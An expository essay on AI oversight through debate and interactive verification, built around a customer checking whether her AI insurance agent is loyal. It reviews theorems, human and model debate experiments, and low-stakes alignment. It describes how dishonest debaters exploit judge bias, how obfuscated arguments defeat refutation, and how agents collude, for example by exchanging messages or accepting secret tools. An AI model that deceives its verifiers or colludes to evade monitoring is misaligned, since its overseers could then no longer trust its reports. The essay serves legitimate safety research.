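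Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. Let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the claim through. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

If a correct check catches half of all false claims and the person gets nine checks in ten right, $\bar q$ is 0.55. Each passed check multiplies an evidence score by $1/\bar q$. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the actual risk at or below $\delta$, however powerful the prover is and however it adapts its answers.

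True claims can also be rejected. A true claim is sure to be accepted only if the model answers adequately and the person checks the answer correctly in every round, so each extra round adds another chance of failure. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.5, whatever happened before, and a true claim fails each check with probability 0.02. The last column shows what happens if the prover can exploit a bias in the person every time.

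| Number of checks | A false claim gets through, at most | A true claim gets through | A false claim gets through if the prover can always exploit a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% | 100% |

Five checks make a reasonable compromise in the two middle columns. In the last column, the false claim passes each check with probability 1, so it passes no matter how many checks she runs. Further checks only make her more likely to reject a true claim. The woman may not know that she has the bias. If she thinks each check would catch half of all false claims, she will give five passes an evidence score of 32, although they provide no evidence.

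Choosing the checks at random doesn't solve this problem. Suppose she always assumes that cover for accidental damage includes damage by pets. An agent that wants to sell her a poor policy can choose one whose only serious defect is in that clause. She might draw the clause at random, read it and still approve it.

Without such a bias, several small checks can catch errors more reliably than one big one. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person has to confirm the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. She could multiply them herself, or she could multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which is less work and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Direct multiplication is exact, but the example assumes that a person gets it right only 93.8 per cent of the time, so she might accept a wrong product 6.2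 per cent of the time. Five of the small checks reduce this to 3.3 per cent, and a correct product still passes at least 91 per cent of the time. The comparison depends on an assumed score for how difficult the multiplication is for a person. If that score were half as high, multiplying directly would let a wrong product through only 3.4 per cent of the time.

Small checks work badly when the fault is in a single place. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random each time and gets 90 per cent of the checks right, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks before she can accept it with a 5 per cent risk of missing a fault. The same holds for an agent that made 100 choices, one of which may have been disloyal. A loyal agent would have to pass more than 300 checks by someone who gets one in ten wrong,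 and the probability of passing that the theorem guarantees is practically zero.

The theorem takes $q$ and $c$ as given. According to Zhang and colleagues, $c$ has to hold against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers arranged to be hard to check. An average success rate across people or tasks doesn't establish that. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably. The framework also offers no guarantee for contested judgements or questions about how a program behaves on every input. The woman's questions about her own interests and the agent's disposition are of those kinds.

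### Is there a threshold?

Irving and colleagues discuss one systematic error at length, *belief bias*, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, someone might argue that reliable insurers answer the phone quickly, this insurer does too, and so it is reliable. The conclusion doesn't follow, since unreliable insurers may also answer quickly, but someone who already trusts the company may not notice.

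Belief bias is a particular danger in debate because a debate follows only one line of argument. Bob's case may depend on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Alice doesn't have to attack the premise, because the judge already disbelieves it.

Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE theorem that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. The theorem supports this inference less than it may seem to, because it assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and doesn't show how imperfect a judge can be. Average accuracy can't be the measure, since a judge who is right about 127 numbers out of 128 can still reach the wrong verdict in every debate about how many of them are prime. The threshold would have to concern whether a dishonest debater can steer the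 debate to a question that the judge gets wrong and the honest debater can't correct.

If people are below the threshold, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote, which helps if the judges have different biases. They also suggest training judges, giving the better ones more weight, and finding out which questions people judge badly so that nobody relies on those verdicts. Instructions may also help. Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when told to answer according to what is known rather than what they believe. The evidence on whether time pressure worsens belief bias is mixed. Good debaters would also try to influence the judge's bias, which helps the truth only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

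### Ideas the judge doesn't have

Some ideas may also be beyond a judge, however patiently anyone explains them. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, but the judge has never seen most of the terms in the lemma or the theorem.

Debate can still work despite this, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to an inference whose form the judge can follow. Suppose they agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can then conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. Defenders of debate add that the judge only has to decide which of two statements is more plausible at the point the debate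 has reached, which doesn't require mastering the subject. The honest debater can also win by finding flaws in the false theory, without having to teach a whole rival one.

The reply works best when people can apply a concept by rule. Irving and colleagues concede that people often use complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and that such reasoning is hard to debate. An argument may also rely on a method that the judge has to accept first. If the agent justifies its choice of insurer by combining twenty weak pieces of evidence, the woman has to trust the rules for combining them. Finding flaws in an argument also takes time, so a judge who stops early may favour the simpler one.

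In a long debate, a judge may be able to follow only three statements out of a hundred at a time. In theory that is enough, for the same reason that a beginner can judge a game of Go, but people may find it harder. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

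### From images to short stories

The 2018 debate paper included one experiment, in which the judge was a neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits from six random bright pixels, which it did with 59.4 per cent accuracy. Two debaters then saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six and chose between the two digits. The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 per cent for random pixels and 85.2 per cent for debate.

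The honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar no longer had to name its digit at the start and could win with any wrong digit.

The remaining failures are the most relevant to the question of a biased judge. On random pixels, the judge's errors were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. The debaters could test moves on the judge before making them, so the liar could find the judge's weak points and exploit them repeatedly. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules also helped the liar, because debaters could reveal only bright pixels and the honest one couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

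The first studies with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people who knew a long text write a persuasive argument for a correct answer and another for a wrong one. Reading both arguments didn't make other people more accurate at answering the questions. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), used professional writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32 and had a few minutes to consult the text for each judgement.

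Judges who saw only the text and selected extracts were right 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.5 per cent, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75 per cent sure.

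The next experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), gave a better result. It also used hard questions about long texts, in this case science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long, but the judges could not open the stories. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

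Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 per cent, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. Some verdicts may have had both causes. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the errors occurred because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to miss fewer arguments and better consultants to obscure more evidence, so greater skill should make judges more accurate in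 debate and less accurate in consultancy.

Their evidence for that trend is limited. When they replaced the human experts with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing. They also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

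### Does the rival find evidence or improve judgement?

The main difference between these experiments is how much of the evidence the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the evidence was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge was a weaker model that could see all the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the same pattern in later work. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage, rather than from the judge assessing it better.

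If so, a rival could help the woman a good deal with a long policy that she will never finish reading. It would help her less with understanding why her agent chose that policy, because no passage contains the answer.

Elasky and colleagues then studied the harder case, in which the judge sees everything and has to decide whether a proposed answer is correct. All the participants were language models. A *proposer* solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a *critic* said whether it agreed and argued for its opinion, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

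The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by agreeing with every answer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
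| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where the critic helped, it mainly kept the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the top three rows, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's opening statement.

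Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the rows by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked the answers much less often once there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis. If it applies to people, a rival agent could make the woman less careful, because she might feel that someone else had already checked.

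### Judges who start with an opinion

In 91 per cent of the debates about the science-fiction stories, the judges started with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who did have opinions. Its judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and they assessed factual claims about it with AI systems arguing the case. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and debate also reduced overconfidence among the sceptics.

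In consultancy, judges hear from a single persuasive AI system. When it contradicted judges with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent, which is close to guessing. When it agreed with them, their accuracy barely changed, from 61.3 to 59.5 per cent. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right. So judges can ignore a good argument against what they believe, which is belief bias, or make the opposite mistake and give up a correct belief because of a bad argument, as these judges did. Someone with an untrustworthy agent and no rival to consult is in the same position.

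A weaker AI model would be a cheaper judge than a person, but it may handle its prior beliefs worse. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding. In the experiments with models, the researchers gave some judges a correct belief beforehand and others an erroneous one. Debate moved both groups further in the direction they already leaned. In the condition with the largest shifts, accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points among judges with the correct belief and fell by 9.1 points among those with the erroneous one. Confidence fell in every condition, even where accuracy improved, so lower confidence didn't show that a judge had become less reliable.

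The difficulty of the question also matters. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer exam questions and Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, interrogate it. They counted how often Sonnet kept its first answer and Haiku accepted it.

| Questions | Correct first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions | 66.9% | 14.9% |
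| Humanity's Last Exam, 513 harder questions | 25.0% | 32.1% |

Haiku's acceptance of an answer was useful evidence of correctness on the science questions but not on the harder exam, where Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

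They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. It succeeded in 6.1 per cent of cases, and in 9.1 per cent when the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance. These figures cover only two sets of instructions, and a prover trained to fool this particular verifier might do much better. Haiku also chose its own questions and followed no prescribed checks, so the figures don't test the theorem.

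### Experiments with an answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers could measure accuracy only because they knew the right answers. The images had labels, the programs had to pass tests, and careful readers with unlimited time had agreed on the answers to questions about the stories. For the claims about COVID-19, the researchers compared the verdicts with what they took to be the facts.

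The answer key also helped improve the judges. Parrish and colleagues used it to select the better half of their pool. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every debate so they could learn from their mistakes. Most remedies for belief bias also depend on an answer key, because someone has to know which judges are good before giving them more weight.

Researchers could make an answer key for parts of the loyalty question. They could train some insurance agents to pursue commissions, leave others alone, and ask customers to judge debates about which agents were loyal. That would measure how well people recognise the kinds of disloyalty that researchers think of planting. But to make a key for what counts as serving a customer, researchers would first have to decide between her stated wishes and her best interests, and the key would only record that decision.

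The woman also differs from the judges in these experiments because she has a stake in the verdict. If she finds her agent disloyal, she has to replace it and review a year of its decisions. She may like the agent, which has probably been polite and useful every day. It can also learn from a year of her messages what kind of explanation she accepts, much as the debaters in the image game could try out their moves on the judge. The judges in the COVID-19 study had opinions about the subject but no reason to be attached to either debater.

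Trusting the agent isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that the agent is loyal, and a rival shows her something that would be five times as likely if the agent were disloyal. She should then be about 79 per cent sure. After three independent discoveries of this kind, she should be only 13 per cent sure. But if she likes the agent enough to find an innocent explanation each time, and so judges every discovery just as likely from a loyal agent as from a disloyal one, she will still be 95 per cent sure after thirty.

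## Does the verifier have an honest opponent to set against the agent?

In that example, someone had to make the discoveries and bring them to her. The theorems differ in what they assume about whoever does this. A single-prover proof needs no second prover, because the verifier's own random draws expose a lie as long as the prover can't predict them. MIP = NEXP, the theorem about cooperating provers, holds even if all the provers lie together, but the verifier has to keep them from communicating. In debate, both sides may hear everything, but each must play to win, and the side that is right must be able to show it.

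Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they leave experiments to determine whether this holds in any particular setting. A debate fails if the opponent can't find the agent's lie, or finds it and keeps quiet.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people play the debaters on puzzles from a physics book, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. *Writeup* reports that they wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early debates fell short of this target, even when clever judges spent about an hour on one.

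The team dealt with several of the liars' tricks by changing the rules. A liar could let "the iceberg" include the air bubble at one step and exclude it at the next. The team added cross-examination, in which an earlier copy of the liar has to say what the term means before it is clear which meaning will be convenient. A liar could also steer the debate towards irrelevant points, so a later rule made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is wins those points back, but a liar looking for a mistake in a sound argument never does.

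One trick, the *obfuscated argument*, survived. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has found them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range up to its square root into 1,024 intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that a false one exists, but neither knows which. If Bob picks an interval at random, he has one chance in 1,024 of being right. Alice then divides that interval in the same way, and after two rounds his chance is about one in a million.

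Bob can defend the quick test with a proof that it works, but Alice can reply that his proof also contains a mistake that she can't locate. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, and so is almost every interval she checks in Alice's argument. The judge needs a rule for flaws that a debater alleges but can't find. If she ignores them, obfuscated arguments win, but if she counts them, a liar can defeat any long honest argument by alleging one.

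Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would defeat debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is easier to find than a factor. They worry more about ordinary subjects, because they could construct similar arguments for all the physics puzzles they studied. In their method, the liar chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer. After repeating this, the liar is either defending something true or has a stock of false claims to build on, and doesn't need to know which.

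The rival to the woman's agent could face the same difficulty. It may have learned from thousands of past cases that a policy is bad for houses like hers, while her agent defends buying it in 200 plausible steps. The rival is right, but it can't work out from those cases which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that with debaters limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur), in which Merlin supplies a written proof and Arthur tosses coins while checking it. MA is barely larger than NP, as far as anyone knows, so most of the gain from NP to PSPACE is lost. If there is time to check enough steps to catch a single flaw, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

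The evidence that practised liars can do this reliably is limited. In an interview with Filan (2021) on the AXRP podcast, Barnes was pessimistic, but she said that the team had built and looked over a number of such arguments without firmly establishing the point by experiment.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that this version may be far too long. If its length grows as the cube of the AI's own computation, a thousand steps become a billion. The post also explores a defence in which Bob sets Alice problems of the same kind, with answers he has planted. He could multiply two large primes and ask her which interval contains a factor of the product. If she can't say, her failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 means very little. This defence works for some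 kinds of problem but not others.

### An opponent who only has to be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) makes Bob's job easier. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than which one is false.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely a yes is.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob gives a probability for each, taking the earlier ones into account.
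3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They then split that sub-claim in the same way.
4. At the bottom, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and Bob loses as many. On the way down, she also earns points if she correctly predicts how his probabilities for the parts will disagree with the one he gave for the whole.

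Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. He can still be certain that they aren't all true, because each probability may depend on the sub-claims before it. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim whose probability he got wrong. She will probably pick a true one, so his error is one percentage point, and if she obfuscates again in the next round, it shrinks to a hundredth of a point, so she earns almost nothing. The burden of finding the flaw has moved from Bob to Alice, who made the argument.

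An honest Alice can suffer from the same rule. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob again calls each one 99 per cent likely, this time independently of the others. The conclusion then looks only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

likely, although Alice can't point to any error larger than one percentage point. To guarantee that she can win, the theorem requires her argument to be *stable*. Write $p_i$ for the true probabilities of the sub-claims and $q_i$ for any others. In the version that the main theorem uses, stability means

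$$|p_i - q_i| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \big|\Pr\nolimits_p[\text{conclusion}] - \Pr\nolimits_q[\text{conclusion}]\big| < \varepsilon/2.$$

In the example, a change of one point in each sub-claim moves the conclusion by 63 points, so the argument is far from stable.

Only completeness depends on this condition. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument, but an honest Alice may fail to prove a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by supporting each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This puts the judge's safety at risk again, because the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If the woman's agent cites ten favourable reviews of an insurer and they all repeat the same press release, the vote will be stable but may be wrong.

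The guarantee has other limits. It covers the average over many questions, whereas she is asking about one agent. The compute needed to run Bob in the general case grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so the theorem keeps that number fixed. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

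### Fifty papers out of 99

The more recent protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question separately rather than only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her sub-claims at random. He doesn't estimate anything in either case.

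In the example about the majority of papers in a field, suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 support the statistical assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. A random pick exposes one of them with probability at least 17/66, just over the minimum of 1/4 for any claim that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. After ten picks, she escapes only about 5 per cent of the time. If she instead claims that 50 papers support it, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

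The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ of her argument captures this difference. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$. Every set $B$ of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and $\rho$ is the smallest total that allows this:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every such } B.$$

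If Alice claims 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough and the total is about 3.9, but if she claims 50, each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of the sets $B$, so their combined weight is at least 1, and he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. He doesn't need to know which answers are false. With $d$ layers of sub-claims, his chance of following a false claim through every layer is at least $\rho^{-d}$, so they have to repeat the debate many times. For $\rho = 4$ and three layers, it takes about 190 runs to catch a lie 95 per cent of the time.

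Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that no other protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box, even if the checker can see Alice's whole tree of sub-claims and has an honest Bob to help. If the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and the checker is to be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the person's answers may be, it needs at least

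$$(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

judgements. To be right about the claim of 50 papers 90 per cent of the time, it has to ask about at least 40 of them.

Li and colleagues conclude that progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, which all earlier theory of debate shares. Cleverer rules of debate won't help as long as each answer reveals nothing about the others, but knowing how the answers are related might. For instance, if the woman accepts an exclusion, she will presumably accept a milder version of it, so one answer could settle several questions. The low-degree oracles that Chen and colleagues study have a mathematical structure of this kind.

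An agent's claim that every choice it made was loyal is as fragile as the claim about 50 papers. Both protocols protect the woman from believing a false claim of this kind, but a loyal agent may be unable to prove its loyalty.

### What makes an opponent speak up

In the theorems, the opponent is willing to challenge the agent because the rules make debate zero-sum, so neither side has anything to offer the other. Irving and colleagues point out that even debaters who remember earlier debates do best to treat each one separately, so they gain nothing from a bargain to overlook each other's lies.

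That reasoning holds only if the debaters care only about the score. If both prefer that the woman stay with her current supplier, both gain from a debate that reveals nothing.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and to accept whatever both debaters agree on. Training can work even if the assumption is false. If judges who make it prefer honesty to each dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best way to win, and debaters that train for long enough should discover this. But the woman is judging a single debate, not training debaters, and if both debaters tell the same lie, she will believe it if she follows those instructions. Barnes similarly told Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

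### Who supplies the opponent?

The designers of debate usually intend the opponent to be a second copy of the same model, with exactly the same ability and knowledge. Cross-examination depends on this, because the honest debater has to predict how an earlier copy of its opponent will answer. As Barnes described the hope to Filan, one copy proposes a plan, and the other says that the real reason for the plan is that it would give the model power. In the woman's case, the copy would say that her agent chose the policy for the commission. It has every reason to make that accusation if it is trying to win and can support the claim.

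But a copy also inherits whatever made the original disloyal. A model with a secret loyalty to an insurer may prefer losing the debate to exposing that insurer. If the original misunderstands a clause, the copy will misunderstand it too. A copy that accuses the original also accuses itself, and it may have a reason to stay silent if it expects the supplier to retrain both. She can get a copy only from the supplier, which can tell it what to say.

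A different model from the same supplier may have been trained differently, so it might not share the fault. Whether it is honest depends on where the first model's disloyalty came from. If an outsider planted the disloyalty through the training data without the supplier's knowledge, the supplier would want to find it and could give the second model full access to the first. If the supplier itself decided to favour the insurer that pays the commission, it profits if the second model doesn't report the disloyalty, and it also writes that model's instructions.

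A competitor's model has the clearest motive to expose the agent, because the competitor may gain a customer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a historical example of what such an opponent could do. Robert Moses, an official who never held elected office, drafted laws for New York State and included a few phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. To catch him, they would have needed an "anti-Robert Moses", an equally skilled lawyer who read every draft looking for such phrases. A competitor's agent could read her policy the same way.

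The competitor gains if she believes that her agent is disloyal, whether or not it is. If the competitor accuses loyal and disloyal agents alike, she learns nothing from the accusation itself and should consider only the evidence that comes with it. A rule like the payments in the physics debates would discourage baseless accusations. Suppose a new customer is worth £100 to the competitor, and it forfeits £20 if its accusation fails. It gains by accusing only if it expects to succeed more than one time in six. This helps as long as she can tell a good accusation from a bad one.

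A competitor also has less information. It can read the policy, but it can't see the agent's weights or instructions, or reliably predict the agent's answers under cross-examination. It might also take commission from the same insurer. Exposing the practice would then cost it money, and it could do better by accusing the agent of something else.

### Opponents that cooperate

Keeping provers apart is harder with software agents than with the detective's two suspects. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages. If copies under cross-examination can exchange messages too, they can agree on their answers, and the judge no longer has the fixed table of answers that the method relies on.

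Models may also accept an offer to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic two secret tools for colluding in competitive games, and varied what the offer said about observation. For one tool, all four models accepted every neutrally described offer that mentioned no observer. The two OpenAI models accepted both neutrally described tools even when the offer said an outside evaluator could inspect the decision. Accepting a neutrally described tool is weak evidence of an intention to cheat, since models generally use the tools they receive. But it suggests that competition alone doesn't make a model refuse.

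Collusion doesn't require a secret channel either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies pairs of agents in which one may approve the other's work only if it has a complete log, but the channel between them is too small to carry one. The agent can earn its reward by approving the work anyway. The researchers then stop the rewards or replace the partner to test whether the agent keeps approving work without the log. Replacing the partner is the more important test for the woman, because she might hope to break up a collusion by bringing in a new opponent.

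Outside monitors have the most trouble when they need to act early. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that AI judges were far worse at recognising collusion before the colluding agents voted than afterwards, when the votes revealed it. A debate about loyalty may have no such vote. If the opponent colludes by leaving something out, its silence looks the same as if there had been nothing to find.

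### What a silent rival is worth

Chen and colleagues doubt that real AI models will be equally able and properly motivated. They are especially worried about the requirement that one debater be truthful, because it rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Defenders of debate can answer that they don't have to assume the debaters are honest by character, because training should make them truthful if lies lose. The theorem on doubly-efficient debate proves that refuting a lie is easier than defending it when the debaters can write out the computation in steps that a human can judge. Obfuscated arguments show that refuting a lie can be harder when there are too many steps to write out, though newer protocols partly solve this problem. So the objection is strongest where nobody can write out the reasoning, or where training has rewarded something besides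 winning.

Barnes gave Filan a more general reason to take competition seriously. If people can't favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched agents argue for opposite answers, it is hard to see what would work better. An imperfect rival also has some value, because it may find something the woman would have missed.

How much a rival's silence should reassure the verifier depends on the rival's ability to detect disloyalty and its willingness to report it. Suppose she starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that her agent is disloyal, and a rival examines the agent and reports nothing. If the rival detects disloyalty 80 per cent of the time, always reports it and never accuses a loyal agent, her suspicion should fall to about 1 per cent. If it reports only half of what it finds, it exposes only 40 per cent of disloyal agents, and her suspicion should fall only to about 3 per cent.

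Asking more rivals helps if their reasons for keeping quiet are unrelated. Each of these less willing rivals says nothing about a disloyal agent 60 per cent of the time, so three of them would all stay silent about 22 per cent of the time, and their silence would lower her suspicion to about 1.1 per cent. But if all three take commission from the same insurer, they may keep quiet in the same half of cases. Her suspicion then stays at about 2.6 per cent, however many more such rivals she asks.

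## Can the verifier act on a winning argument?

Suppose a rival does speak up and shows the woman that her agent picked the policy for the commission. The agent has no answer, so she rules against it. A verifier in one of the theorems would now be finished, because it outputs only a single bit, accept or reject, but the woman still has the policy and the agent. The inventors of debate did have a use for that bit, but it applies to people who train agents.

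### A verdict as a reward

Irving and colleagues call alignment "a training-time problem", since it is difficult to repair a badly trained agent's behaviour and incentives afterwards. In their plan, the verdict on each debate goes to a training algorithm, which adjusts the agents' weights to make winning more likely. Few verdicts need to come from a person, because another model can predict what human judges would say. An agent that acts in the world needs one debate per action during training. Once training is over, agents can answer or act without a debate.

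The algorithm in this plan makes slight changes to billions of weights and continues in whatever direction wins more often, so one bit per debate is enough if there are plenty of debates. No single verdict matters much, and the algorithm doesn't need an explanation of what was wrong with a losing argument.

The woman has a finished agent and gives one verdict, which won't change the agent unless the supplier collects it and trains on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do keep the debate running while the system is in use, but only to filter its answers.

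### When a verdict comes too late

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They argue that training by debate could keep the agent's share of wrong answers below a small limit. To keep it there after deployment, they propose that debaters argue over every answer and action, and that the company keep retraining the agent on the verdicts.

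Some wrong answers will still get through, so the argument works only where the company can afford them. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, had already defined this condition. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The setting is *low-stakes* if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. The total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned agent, should then stay within a constant multiple of

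$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}.$$

Theorists can prove such a bound for simple training problems, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

Suppose an agent buys groceries, can waste at most £50 at a time, and makes 20 purchases before each retraining takes effect. Then $\rho k$ is £1,000. Ignoring the constant, the bound is £100,000 over 10,000 purchases, or £10 each. Over a million purchases, the bound falls to £1 each. The agent may do badly for a while whenever circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

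A single mistake about house insurance can cost the woman the £180,000 it takes to rebuild her only house, and later retraining won't recover the money. The same business may still be low-stakes for the supplier, because the bound applies to the total across all its customers. If it has a million customers, one uninsured house is a tiny part of that total.

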